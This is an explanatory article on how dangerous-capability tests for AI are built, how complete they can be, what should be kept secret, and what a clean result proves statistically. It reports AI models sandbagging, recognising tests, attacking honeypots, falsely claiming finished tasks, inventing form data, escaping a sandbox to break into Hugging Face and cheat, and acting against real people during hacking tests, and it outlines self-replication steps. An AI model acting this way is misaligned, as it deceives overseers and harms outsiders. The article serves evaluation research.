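# Completeness and secrecy of tests for dangerous AI capabilities

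## What these tests measure and what completeness would mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, regardless of whether it is inclined to. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and some independent groups run these tests on new models. The tests cover abilities such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a biological weapon, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) to computers its developer does not control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations to make decisions about releasing models.

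Two questions about tests for dangerous AI capabilities remain unsettled: whether a set of tests can be designed once and be complete, and whether the contents should be kept secret from the public, developers and the models. The questions are related because a public test may end up in models' training data, which would make its results unreliable and mean it has to be replaced. A secret test stays useful for longer, but outsiders can't see what it leaves out.

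### Ability and inclination

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defined this kind of testing, and later writers cite it as the origin. The testing began slightly earlier, though. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread on their own. The 2023 paper distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to use those abilities harmfully.

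The paper gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list of nine dangerous capabilities an AI system could have: offensive hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and self-proliferation (escaping, earning money and using it to run more AI systems). The paper is concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

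Testers need to measure a model's abilities separately from its behavior because a well-behaved model may still do harm when someone with bad intentions directs it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of causing extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it turned out to have harmful goals. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm; the actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user wants and which filters screen its output.

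Measurements of a model's dangerous abilities and of its inclination to use them can move in opposite directions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger hacker than its earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a "honeypot", a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

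A clean record on honeypots is weaker evidence if the model noticed the set-up. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common. Evaluation awareness can also spoil a capability test if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it could. A developer can sandbag too, by testing its model in a way that keeps the scores down.

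### One hacking evaluation, step by step

Offensive hacking makes a convenient example, because AISI and OpenAI both published fairly detailed accounts of such tests in 2026.

The evaluator begins with a threat model, which states who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI model would contribute. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder. A criminal group or a state already has some of the rungs (money, skill, access), and the risk depends on which of the missing ones the model supplies. The same model can therefore pose very different risks when different actors use it. The worst hacking threat in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models, is roughly that a single actor uses a model to find and exploit flaws in all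 kinds of software, and so breaks into military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The evaluator uses the threat model to derive a task suite, the set of tasks or questions in the evaluation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers an Anthropic model, describes two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Such tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also built a cyber range, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", on which a full attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the network. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human 20 hours.

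Test results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that the evaluator uses to get a model's best performance. In hacking, a large part of elicitation is the amount of computation allowed. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each attempt on the range, and Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at that limit. Configuration matters too. OpenAI's published results for Astra come from a version with special access for defensive security work, not the default product.

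Scoring requires an answer key, which contains the correct answers, and a grader, which is the program or person that scores the model's attempts. For a capture-the-flag task, the key is the flag. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest class of these tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A range allows finer scoring because the evaluator can count the steps a model completes. On one 32-step range, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

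A score means little without a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer expects a meaningful increase in risk. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

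No benchmark score translates directly into that wording. Comparing the two takes a lot of judgement, as the assessment of Astra shows. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data or in what it can read during the test. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT‑5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, Astra also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it.

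The last step is a decision, and several developers settle in advance what a crossed threshold will trigger, in what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. Under OpenAI's policy, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them while still in development. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that it then released the model on 3 September. The company planned at first to give only a group of testers access for advanced hacking work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards may block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

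### Four senses of completeness

A model passes a dangerous-capability test, or gets a clean result, when it fails to do the harmful tasks. A task suite would be complete if passing it ruled out every dangerous capability that its designers want to detect. A clean result for a dangerous model is a false certification. This can happen in four ways, each corresponding to a different sense of "complete".

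In the broadest sense, completeness is about which threats the tests cover. Shevlane and colleagues asked that evaluations cover "as many plausible extreme risk threat models as possible", which implies that some will be missed. At least one developer has promised more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that requires a "compelling case" that no threat model with a substantial amount of risk goes untested. The reviewers scored that policy at 25% for how precisely it defined its method, and complained that it did not explain how to make such a case in practice.

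OpenAI keeps a list of threats that it tracks closely. A threat goes on this list only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can construct or adopt a test for it. Some threats that don't meet all five go on a secondary list for research, which included nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025. OpenAI reviews the main list periodically, but under this rule it can include only threats for which somebody has a workable test.

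A suite that covers the right threats may still leave out some of the ways a model could bring them about. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could conclude only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focused on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

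Two biology studies cited by CSIS are a similar case. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The studies test different steps toward the same threat, so an evaluator who had run only one would have had a wrong, or at least incomplete, picture.

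The third sense is about elicitation, meaning whether the evaluators saw the model's best performance. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step significantly improved its results. Evaluators sometimes limit a model on purpose. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it caps one set of tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

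The fourth sense concerns time, since a result may be right on the day of the test and wrong some weeks later. After its first report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later saved state of the same model under the same name. The newer checkpoint took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one, and completed the previously unsolved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A result may also become outdated because a model gains the use of software, or of other models, that did not exist when the evaluators ran their test.

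The suite also becomes less useful as models improve. By the time of that report, AISI's capped tasks were close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes them. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Making a test more complete in one way does not make up for gaps in another. For example, a larger token budget will reveal more of what a model can do on an undefended network, but it leaves defended networks untested.

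### What an evaluator can withhold, and from whom

An evaluation has at least seven parts that its owner can disclose or withhold separately, so describing a whole test as published or hidden is too imprecise.

| Part | What it contains | In a hacking evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Actor, steps to the harm, the model's contribution | One attacker uses a model to break into industrial systems |
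| Task descriptions | Kind, number and difficulty of tasks | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network |
| Exact items | The tasks as the model receives them | The network itself, with its weaknesses |
| Answer keys and graders | Correct answers and the means of scoring | The flags and the program that checks them |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools, extra training, computing time | The token budget and the software through which the model acts |
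| Thresholds | The level of ability that triggers a response | The wording of High and Critical |
| Results | Scores and the conclusions from them | An average of 22 steps out of 32 |

Several of these parts can carry an information hazard, which is the risk that someone will learn true information and misuse it. Shevlane and colleagues discussed this risk separately for results, test datasets and elicitation techniques. They also suggested that evaluators keep a held-out set of test items, withheld from the public and, as far as possible, from developers, so that nobody can train a model on them.

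Researchers might find faults in a test from material made public about it, but attackers might also learn from that material. Rival developers can use a competitor's results to learn about its next product, and Shevlane and colleagues feared that this could push them to rush their own releases. One option they proposed was for developers to tell each other when a model has crossed a high threshold, but withhold the finer detail until release.

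The developer being tested is a separate audience because it has a motive to pass, and the same paper compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. When an outside evaluator holds the test, the developer usually has its own secrets to protect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can grant into access to the model, information about it, and time, and defines three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can use the model only from the outside and know very little about it, while at the highest they can examine its internal workings and have comprehensive information about it.

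Governments may write tests, as AISI does, or only receive the results. They also hold classified information, and OpenAI's policy on nuclear and radiological risks provides for consulting the US government with that information in mind.

The model being tested can also learn a test's contents from its training data, long before anyone runs the test, and it may look for the answers during the test. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Keeping answers from such models requires computer security as well as decisions about what to publish.

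## Why the list of threats and tasks stays open

People write tests for dangerous capabilities by starting from a list of threats they have thought of. A test suite that never needed updating would require that list to be complete, and its tasks would have to stay hard enough to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. The evidence is against both conditions, although there is a good argument that a suite doesn't need a complete list of threats.

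### What a clean result takes for granted

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what an evaluator has to assume before a clean result counts as evidence that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart consider whether anyone could justify each main assumption for misuse, where a person directs the model, and for autonomy, where the model causes harm by itself. The paper contains no experiments, so its assumptions are worth comparing with what testers have found since.

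The broadest assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could perhaps justify this for misuse, since they only need to find the routes that malicious people would find. Finding those routes is still hard if the malicious people work for a state. They are more pessimistic about autonomy, because a model may notice a route that no human has considered. Evaluators can ask a former hacker how hackers work, but they have nobody to ask about routes that only a model would notice.

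Developers also test today's model partly to judge whether the next one will be safe, so the list has to cover threats that no current model could carry out. Barnett and Thiergart think that justifying such a list would take either a complete map of future threats or a convincing argument that new models will be unable to exploit threats nobody anticipated. They think nobody can yet justify a list for misuse, and that justifying one for autonomy isn't feasible at all.

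Developers often rely on precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect a model to show before the dangerous one. If a model shows a precursor, the developer stops or adds protections. This works only if no model acquires the dangerous ability without the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably come in a predictable order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. But they know of no good method for establishing such an order in general.

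Models' uneven abilities are a reason to keep the list open. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed long, realistic tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Agents could keep up long programming projects, but the tasks they could handle by looking at a screen and clicking were 10 to 100 times shorter than the ones they could handle in text. Most people learn to click through a website long before they can write a compiler, so an evaluator who took human learning as a guide would have expected agents to be better at clicking than at programming.

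A precursor also has to appear early enough for the developer to respond. If a developer tests every three months and needs two months to respond, the precursor has to appear more than five months before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how long this gap will be, and that the precursor and the dangerous ability could arrive together if both depend on some third factor.

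AISI's hacking results show how quickly an estimate of the gap can go out of date. AISI measures hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need, and tracks how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. If the precursor is a one-hour task and the dangerous ability corresponds to an eight-hour task, the gap is three doublings, which would give 24 months of warning on the earlier estimate and about 14 on the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the later estimate as well. AISI does not know whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

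### The argument from shared steps

The best reply is that an evaluator doesn't need to list every threat. Many different routes to a harm may share a few steps. Whatever an escaped model went on to do, for instance, it would need a computer to run on. A model that can't do a step found in every route can't complete any of them, including the ones nobody has written down. If no step is common to all routes, the evaluator can look for a small group of steps such that every route contains at least one of them. A model that can't do any step in the group can't complete any route.

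Safety engineers use a version of this reasoning called fault tree analysis. They start with the accident, ask what would have to happen for it to occur, and break each condition down until they reach events small enough to check. The tree uses "and" to join conditions that must all hold and "or" to join alternatives when any one is enough.

Forgetting an "or" branch in the tree is more dangerous than forgetting an "and" condition. If a branch is missing, a model can fail every task and still cause the harm by that route, so the evaluator would falsely certify it as safe. A missing condition only makes the test too cautious, because a model may complete every task and still be unable to cause the harm. With this argument, the evaluator no longer has to list every threat, but still has to list every alternative way of doing the necessary steps.

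Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning. They consider a task useful only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous activity. They think evaluators who understand the field as well as the attackers do might be able to establish this for misuse. They don't see how anyone could establish it for autonomy, since a model may cause harm in some inhuman way that doesn't require the tested skill.

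### Self-replication, broken into parts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built *RepliBench* with a modified fault tree, which makes it a good test of the argument. RepliBench measures the skills a model would need for self-replication, which means making copies of itself that can spread across the internet. Self-exfiltration is one part of self-replication. AISI's analysis identified four necessary abilities.

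| Ability | Example task in RepliBench | A conceivable way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | A person steals the weights, or the developer has already published them |
| Obtaining resources | Pass an identity check with a generated selfie and a matching fake ID | A human accomplice lends the model an account |
| Replicating onto computers | Install working copies across a network, which must then do the same | An accomplice or a hosting service does the installation |
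| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Short-lived copies spread faster than anyone removes them |

AISI divided the four abilities into 20 evaluations. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. AISI ran the evaluations in a closed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

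In the first round, AISI tested seven models. The best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments. All failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch or to get past realistic protections on weights. Some failures may not have reflected a lack of ability. Some models reported finishing a task without having done anything, and some identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

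AISI later tracked scores on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. Models were still best at the early stages, such as getting money and computers, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

These results give the shared-steps argument some support. Scores rose over more than two years, which is the kind of early warning Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could count on. AISI got that warning without listing everything an escaped model might do, and it learned which steps were holding the models back.

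### Where the breakdown can fail

AISI claims only that models that can't perform the tasks probably can't replicate on their own "under the model we are considering", meaning its breakdown of replication into four abilities. The right-hand column of the table gives a conceivable way around each ability. These are hypothetical, but each would be an "or" branch that lets a model replicate despite failing the matching task.

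AISI comes close to naming one of these branches when it concludes from the failed identity checks that models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". A model that can't forge an ID may still be able to persuade someone to open an account for it, and AISI found that models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

A model might also break into computers instead of renting them, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. That incident wasn't self-replication, but a model that can take over other people's machines may not need to pay or pass an identity check to find somewhere to run.

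Tools built after evaluators write their tasks can open new routes. In the identity check, some models used a separate image generator to make the fake ID. Image generation improved soon after the tests, so AISI expected later models to score substantially higher on this task. An evaluator who had treated the identity check as a permanent barrier would have been wrong for reasons that had little to do with the model's planning or hacking skills.

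A deeper difficulty is that the necessary steps are abstract, while the tests have to be concrete. Almost by definition, a replicating model needs weights, a computer and some way to keep running. But nobody can test "obtaining a computer" in general. AISI had to pick a specific task, such as signing up for an Amazon Web Services account, even though a model could get a computer another way. More specific tasks are easier to score but less likely to be necessary. The evaluator can compensate by adding more tasks for each step, but then the list is open-ended again.

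Other test designers may also divide the same ability differently. *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, sorts its tasks into levels of replication and persistence. It counts both copying a file on one computer and copying it to a neighboring machine as self-replication, although the second is much harder and more relevant to risk. Its tests covered eight models, and the results depended more on efficiency than on raw capability. The same model could therefore get quite different results on two benchmarks meant to measure the same ability.

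Breaking replication into separate steps can also overstate the danger. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate. In the real world, the model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps and could not retry, its chance of completing all four would be about 13%. The institute wants to develop tests of the complete process in realistic security environments, but says the complexity of real systems makes this difficult.

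### What existing benchmarks leave out

Self-replication at least has its own benchmarks. Two reviews have tried to measure how much of the wider field existing benchmarks cover.

The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists 13 capabilities relevant to severe risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked 194,955 questions from six benchmarks against this list. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the questions, after comparing its labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597. For capabilities, the agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

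Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. They found 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 5 on autonomy. Processing several kinds of media was the best-covered capability, with 9,502 questions, but most of those only described a picture or diagram in words.

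The zeros are less alarming than they look. The six benchmarks test such things as academic knowledge, common sense and social bias, so a self-replication task would have been out of place. The sample left out RepliBench, coding benchmarks and SecureBio, which Prandi and colleagues had found in documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also acknowledge that developers commission specialized tests that are often confidential. Gemini missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had assigned, but errors of that size would hardly account for the difference between zero and good coverage.

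The study shows that a developer can't use popular general benchmarks to prove that it has covered the EU's list. The list is also explicitly non-exhaustive, so even a suite with good tests for all 13 capabilities would be incomplete.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at 210 safety benchmarks and asked whether each one could reveal anything its designers didn't already understand. Of these, 170 tested for known risks in predefined ways, for example with a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 dealt with risks that people expect but don't fully understand, often by searching for new examples of a familiar kind of failure. Five took up problems well known elsewhere in machine learning that safety tests don't usually cover. Only two looked for behavior nobody had foreseen. One used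 test questions written by language models, and the other had several models interact with each other.

Yu and colleagues built their sample by searching major conferences and a preprint library for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a safety-related term. They classified papers until they stopped finding new patterns, and a second author cross-checked each classification. They describe the exact counts as indicative. Their definition of safety includes fairness and privacy, so the counts cover safety benchmarks in general, not just dangerous-capability tests. Searching for "benchmark" probably also skewed the results, because teams that look for surprises by letting experts attack a model are less likely to call their work a benchmark.

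Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they leave out. Barnett and Thiergart would require something similar of developers, who would have to publish and justify every assumption behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but not to cite the results as proof of safety. Their approach doesn't require a complete suite of tests, since its aim is to make the gaps visible. Because publishing assumptions can conflict with the need for secrecy, they make an exception for disclosures that would alert malicious people to a new threat.

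### Tasks that models outgrow

Even a finished list of threats would need new tasks, because models get better at the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues name five popular benchmarks that had successors within two years. One is the time-horizon suite from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by the time a skilled human would need. The successors are already approaching their limits, and leaks of test questions into training data can make a benchmark stop being useful even sooner.

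AISI's biology tests are an example of this in a dangerous-capability suite. One set of questions asks for help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. AISI first saw a model beat human experts on these in mid-2024, and by its first Frontier AI Trends Report every leading model it tested could do so. Comparing models with experts therefore no longer distinguished one leading model from another. On a version with images, such as photographs of bacterial colonies, models had given much worse advice than a PhD student would, but they overtook the experts in mid-2025.

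Hacking tasks have become too easy faster. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by 2025 the best models succeeded on half. AISI found that models at that point still rarely got past the early stages of a simulated attack. It reported results for the first three of nine flags on one network, and success rates were low on the second and third. Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's range The Last Ones in April 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the model's newer checkpoint had also finished Cooling Tower by mid-May. AISI then no longer had a range that every model failed.

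Even the newer checkpoint failed many of its attempts, and a better model could score higher, so the ranges were not strictly saturated. But models had already succeeded at least once on each range, so AISI could no longer cite a record of constant failure on either one as evidence that models can't carry out a long attack.

Anthropic has had the same problem with its own tests. Kapoor and colleagues quote its statement that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". High scores on such tests show that a model can do at least what the tasks require, but not how much more it can do. A developer needs to know this if its next threshold is higher than the hardest task.

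Evaluators can write harder tasks, but these cost more to run. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which a team of Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can execute. Evaluators won't run a test that expensive hundreds of times for every new model. So as tasks get longer, evaluators can afford fewer of them, and a test suite that stays hard enough for new models may cover fewer threats.

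### Testing without a fixed list of tasks

Kapoor and colleagues recommend a complementary kind of test called an open-world evaluation. An agent gets one long, messy job, usually in the real world, and people study the record of what it did instead of reducing the run to a score. They may step in when the agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The team's CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is meant to run such evaluations regularly.

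In the first one, the team asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was supposed to be easy. The team wanted to know whether the agent could also deal with security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

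A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only that the agent succeeded. From the logs, Kapoor and colleagues learned that the agent had invented a phone number when Apple's form required one, although it had asked for help with other problems. It had also cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3, without being told to, by handing routine checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval alone would have been a poor way to grade the agent's work. A designer of fixed tasks could now write a test for any of these behaviors, but would have had to anticipate the behavior to write one beforehand.

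An outside team would find it hard to repeat this experiment. Kapoor and colleagues did only one full run, and they acknowledge that two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so researchers can't use such tests to rank models. The internet also changes, and an agent attempting the same task a year later may find a description of the first attempt. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone, and the team's decision to blame the crash on the software rather than the agent was a judgement call. Records of long runs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss things. The team published its logs, so others can check its conclusions even though they can't recreate the run.

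Open-ended tests can add threats to the list, but they can't show that the list is complete. Even if one run is uneventful, something unusual may still happen in another.

A test with fixed tasks can also reveal unforeseen behavior if somebody examines what the agents did. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI made 122 attempts at two of its hacking challenges, using several models. AISI later reported that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that the two companies use to block dangerous requests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports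 that a second organization disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI.

The challenges measured whether an agent could break into a simulated network. They did not test whether it would target strangers along the way, and a program that checks for flags would not have detected this. AISI discovered the behavior when its staff investigated. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes in his blog post *Incident Report*. Even with the records of the runs, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people, so it could not tell whether the agent was confused about where the exercise ended or had disregarded the boundary.

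## What it proves when a model fails a test

Even when an evaluator has identified the right threats and chosen suitable tasks, a model's failure on all of them shows only that one procedure, run a certain number of times, didn't get the model to do the dangerous thing. The model may lack the skill, but the evaluator may also have prompted it badly or stopped too early, or the model may have held back. A success shows much more, because a model that breaks into a test network even once, without having looked up the answer, is able to break into such networks.

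Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful attempt puts a lower bound on a model's ability, since the model can do at least that much, but that failed attempts can't establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has found the best a model can do. More training, better tools or a new way of prompting could turn the failure into a success. Even the lower bound may not hold outside the test. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may not do as well on the problems real attackers face.

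Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a model's performance depends so heavily on the examples and prompts used that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that the model can't do a given dangerous task. They also warn that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, since testers with little access or few resources often miss flaws. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

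Some developers no longer wait for proof of danger before adding safeguards. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI later treated Astra's hacking ability the same way. Developers who take this approach still have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which can be calculated under simplified conditions.

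### How often a dangerous model passes by luck

If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of all prompts of some kind, its chance of giving a harmless answer to one prompt is 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, the result on one doesn't change the odds on the next, so these chances multiply. The model's chance of giving harmless answers to all n prompts is then (1 − p)^n. This is its chance of getting a clean result by luck alone.

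*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security company, applies this formula to existing test sets. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful output in 520 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output is about 0.57%, or one in 174. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^520 = 0.05, since a model with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful output. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

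A model with a 0.1% rate of harmful answers, well below that bound, would pass the test 59% of the time. If people then sent it a million requests of the same kind, it would give about a thousand harmful answers.

| True rate of harmful outputs | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | Trials needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
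| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Detecting a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a rough limit on what anyone could run, and a model that causes harm once in 100,000 trials on average would still pass a test of that size 37% of the time. The largest of the eight public test sets in the preprint has 2,100 items, which is plenty for detecting harms that occur once in a hundred prompts but far too few for rare ones. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such tests are worthless, and asks developers to state which rates their tests could have detected.

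These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, which they rarely are. Test writers often produce a family of prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within a family, from 0 for unrelated prompts to 1 for prompts that always get the same result. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. A model with a 1% rate would then pass about 21% of the time instead of 0.5%. The correction is approximate, but near-duplicates make a false clean result more likely.

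Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but answers to the same prompt aren't independent trials. The report counted only how many prompts produced at least one such answer, so readers can't calculate how often a user would have received one.

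### What a clean result is worth

An evaluator who wants to know what a pass means also has to consider how often an acceptable model would pass. Kaur uses two rates for this. The first, q1, is the chance that a test procedure draws the harm out of a dangerous model. The other, q0, is the chance that the same procedure gives a positive result on an acceptable model. A dangerous model gets a clean result with probability 1 − q1 and an acceptable one with probability 1 − q0, so after n independent repetitions the likelihood ratio is

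((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n.

The evaluator multiplies the earlier odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio of the test result. Suppose a procedure finds the harm in 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. One clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so an evaluator who began with even odds would now put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. Kaur measures such shifts in bits, where each bit halves the odds, and this shift is 3.17 bits.

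A fixed set of prompts usually gives much weaker evidence. An evaluator might run 520 prompts to find out whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, and get no harmful outputs. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower the probability that the rate is 0.1% only from 50% to 44%. This result gives 0.38 bits of evidence, and matching the single procedure above would take about 4,400 prompts.

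The 3.17 bits come from the gap between q1 and q0, so a high q1 alone isn't enough. If a procedure gives a positive result on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean repetitions together provide 2.92 bits, less than one repetition of the better procedure. If both rates are 90%, a clean result provides no evidence. Developers often publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful answer, which has the same weakness because it doesn't measure q0. Kaur chose all these values to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on real procedures.

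An evaluator also has to count trials correctly. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and bases each one on the previous answer, the whole sequence is one trial. A second trial means starting again with another expert, or at least with nothing carried over from the first.

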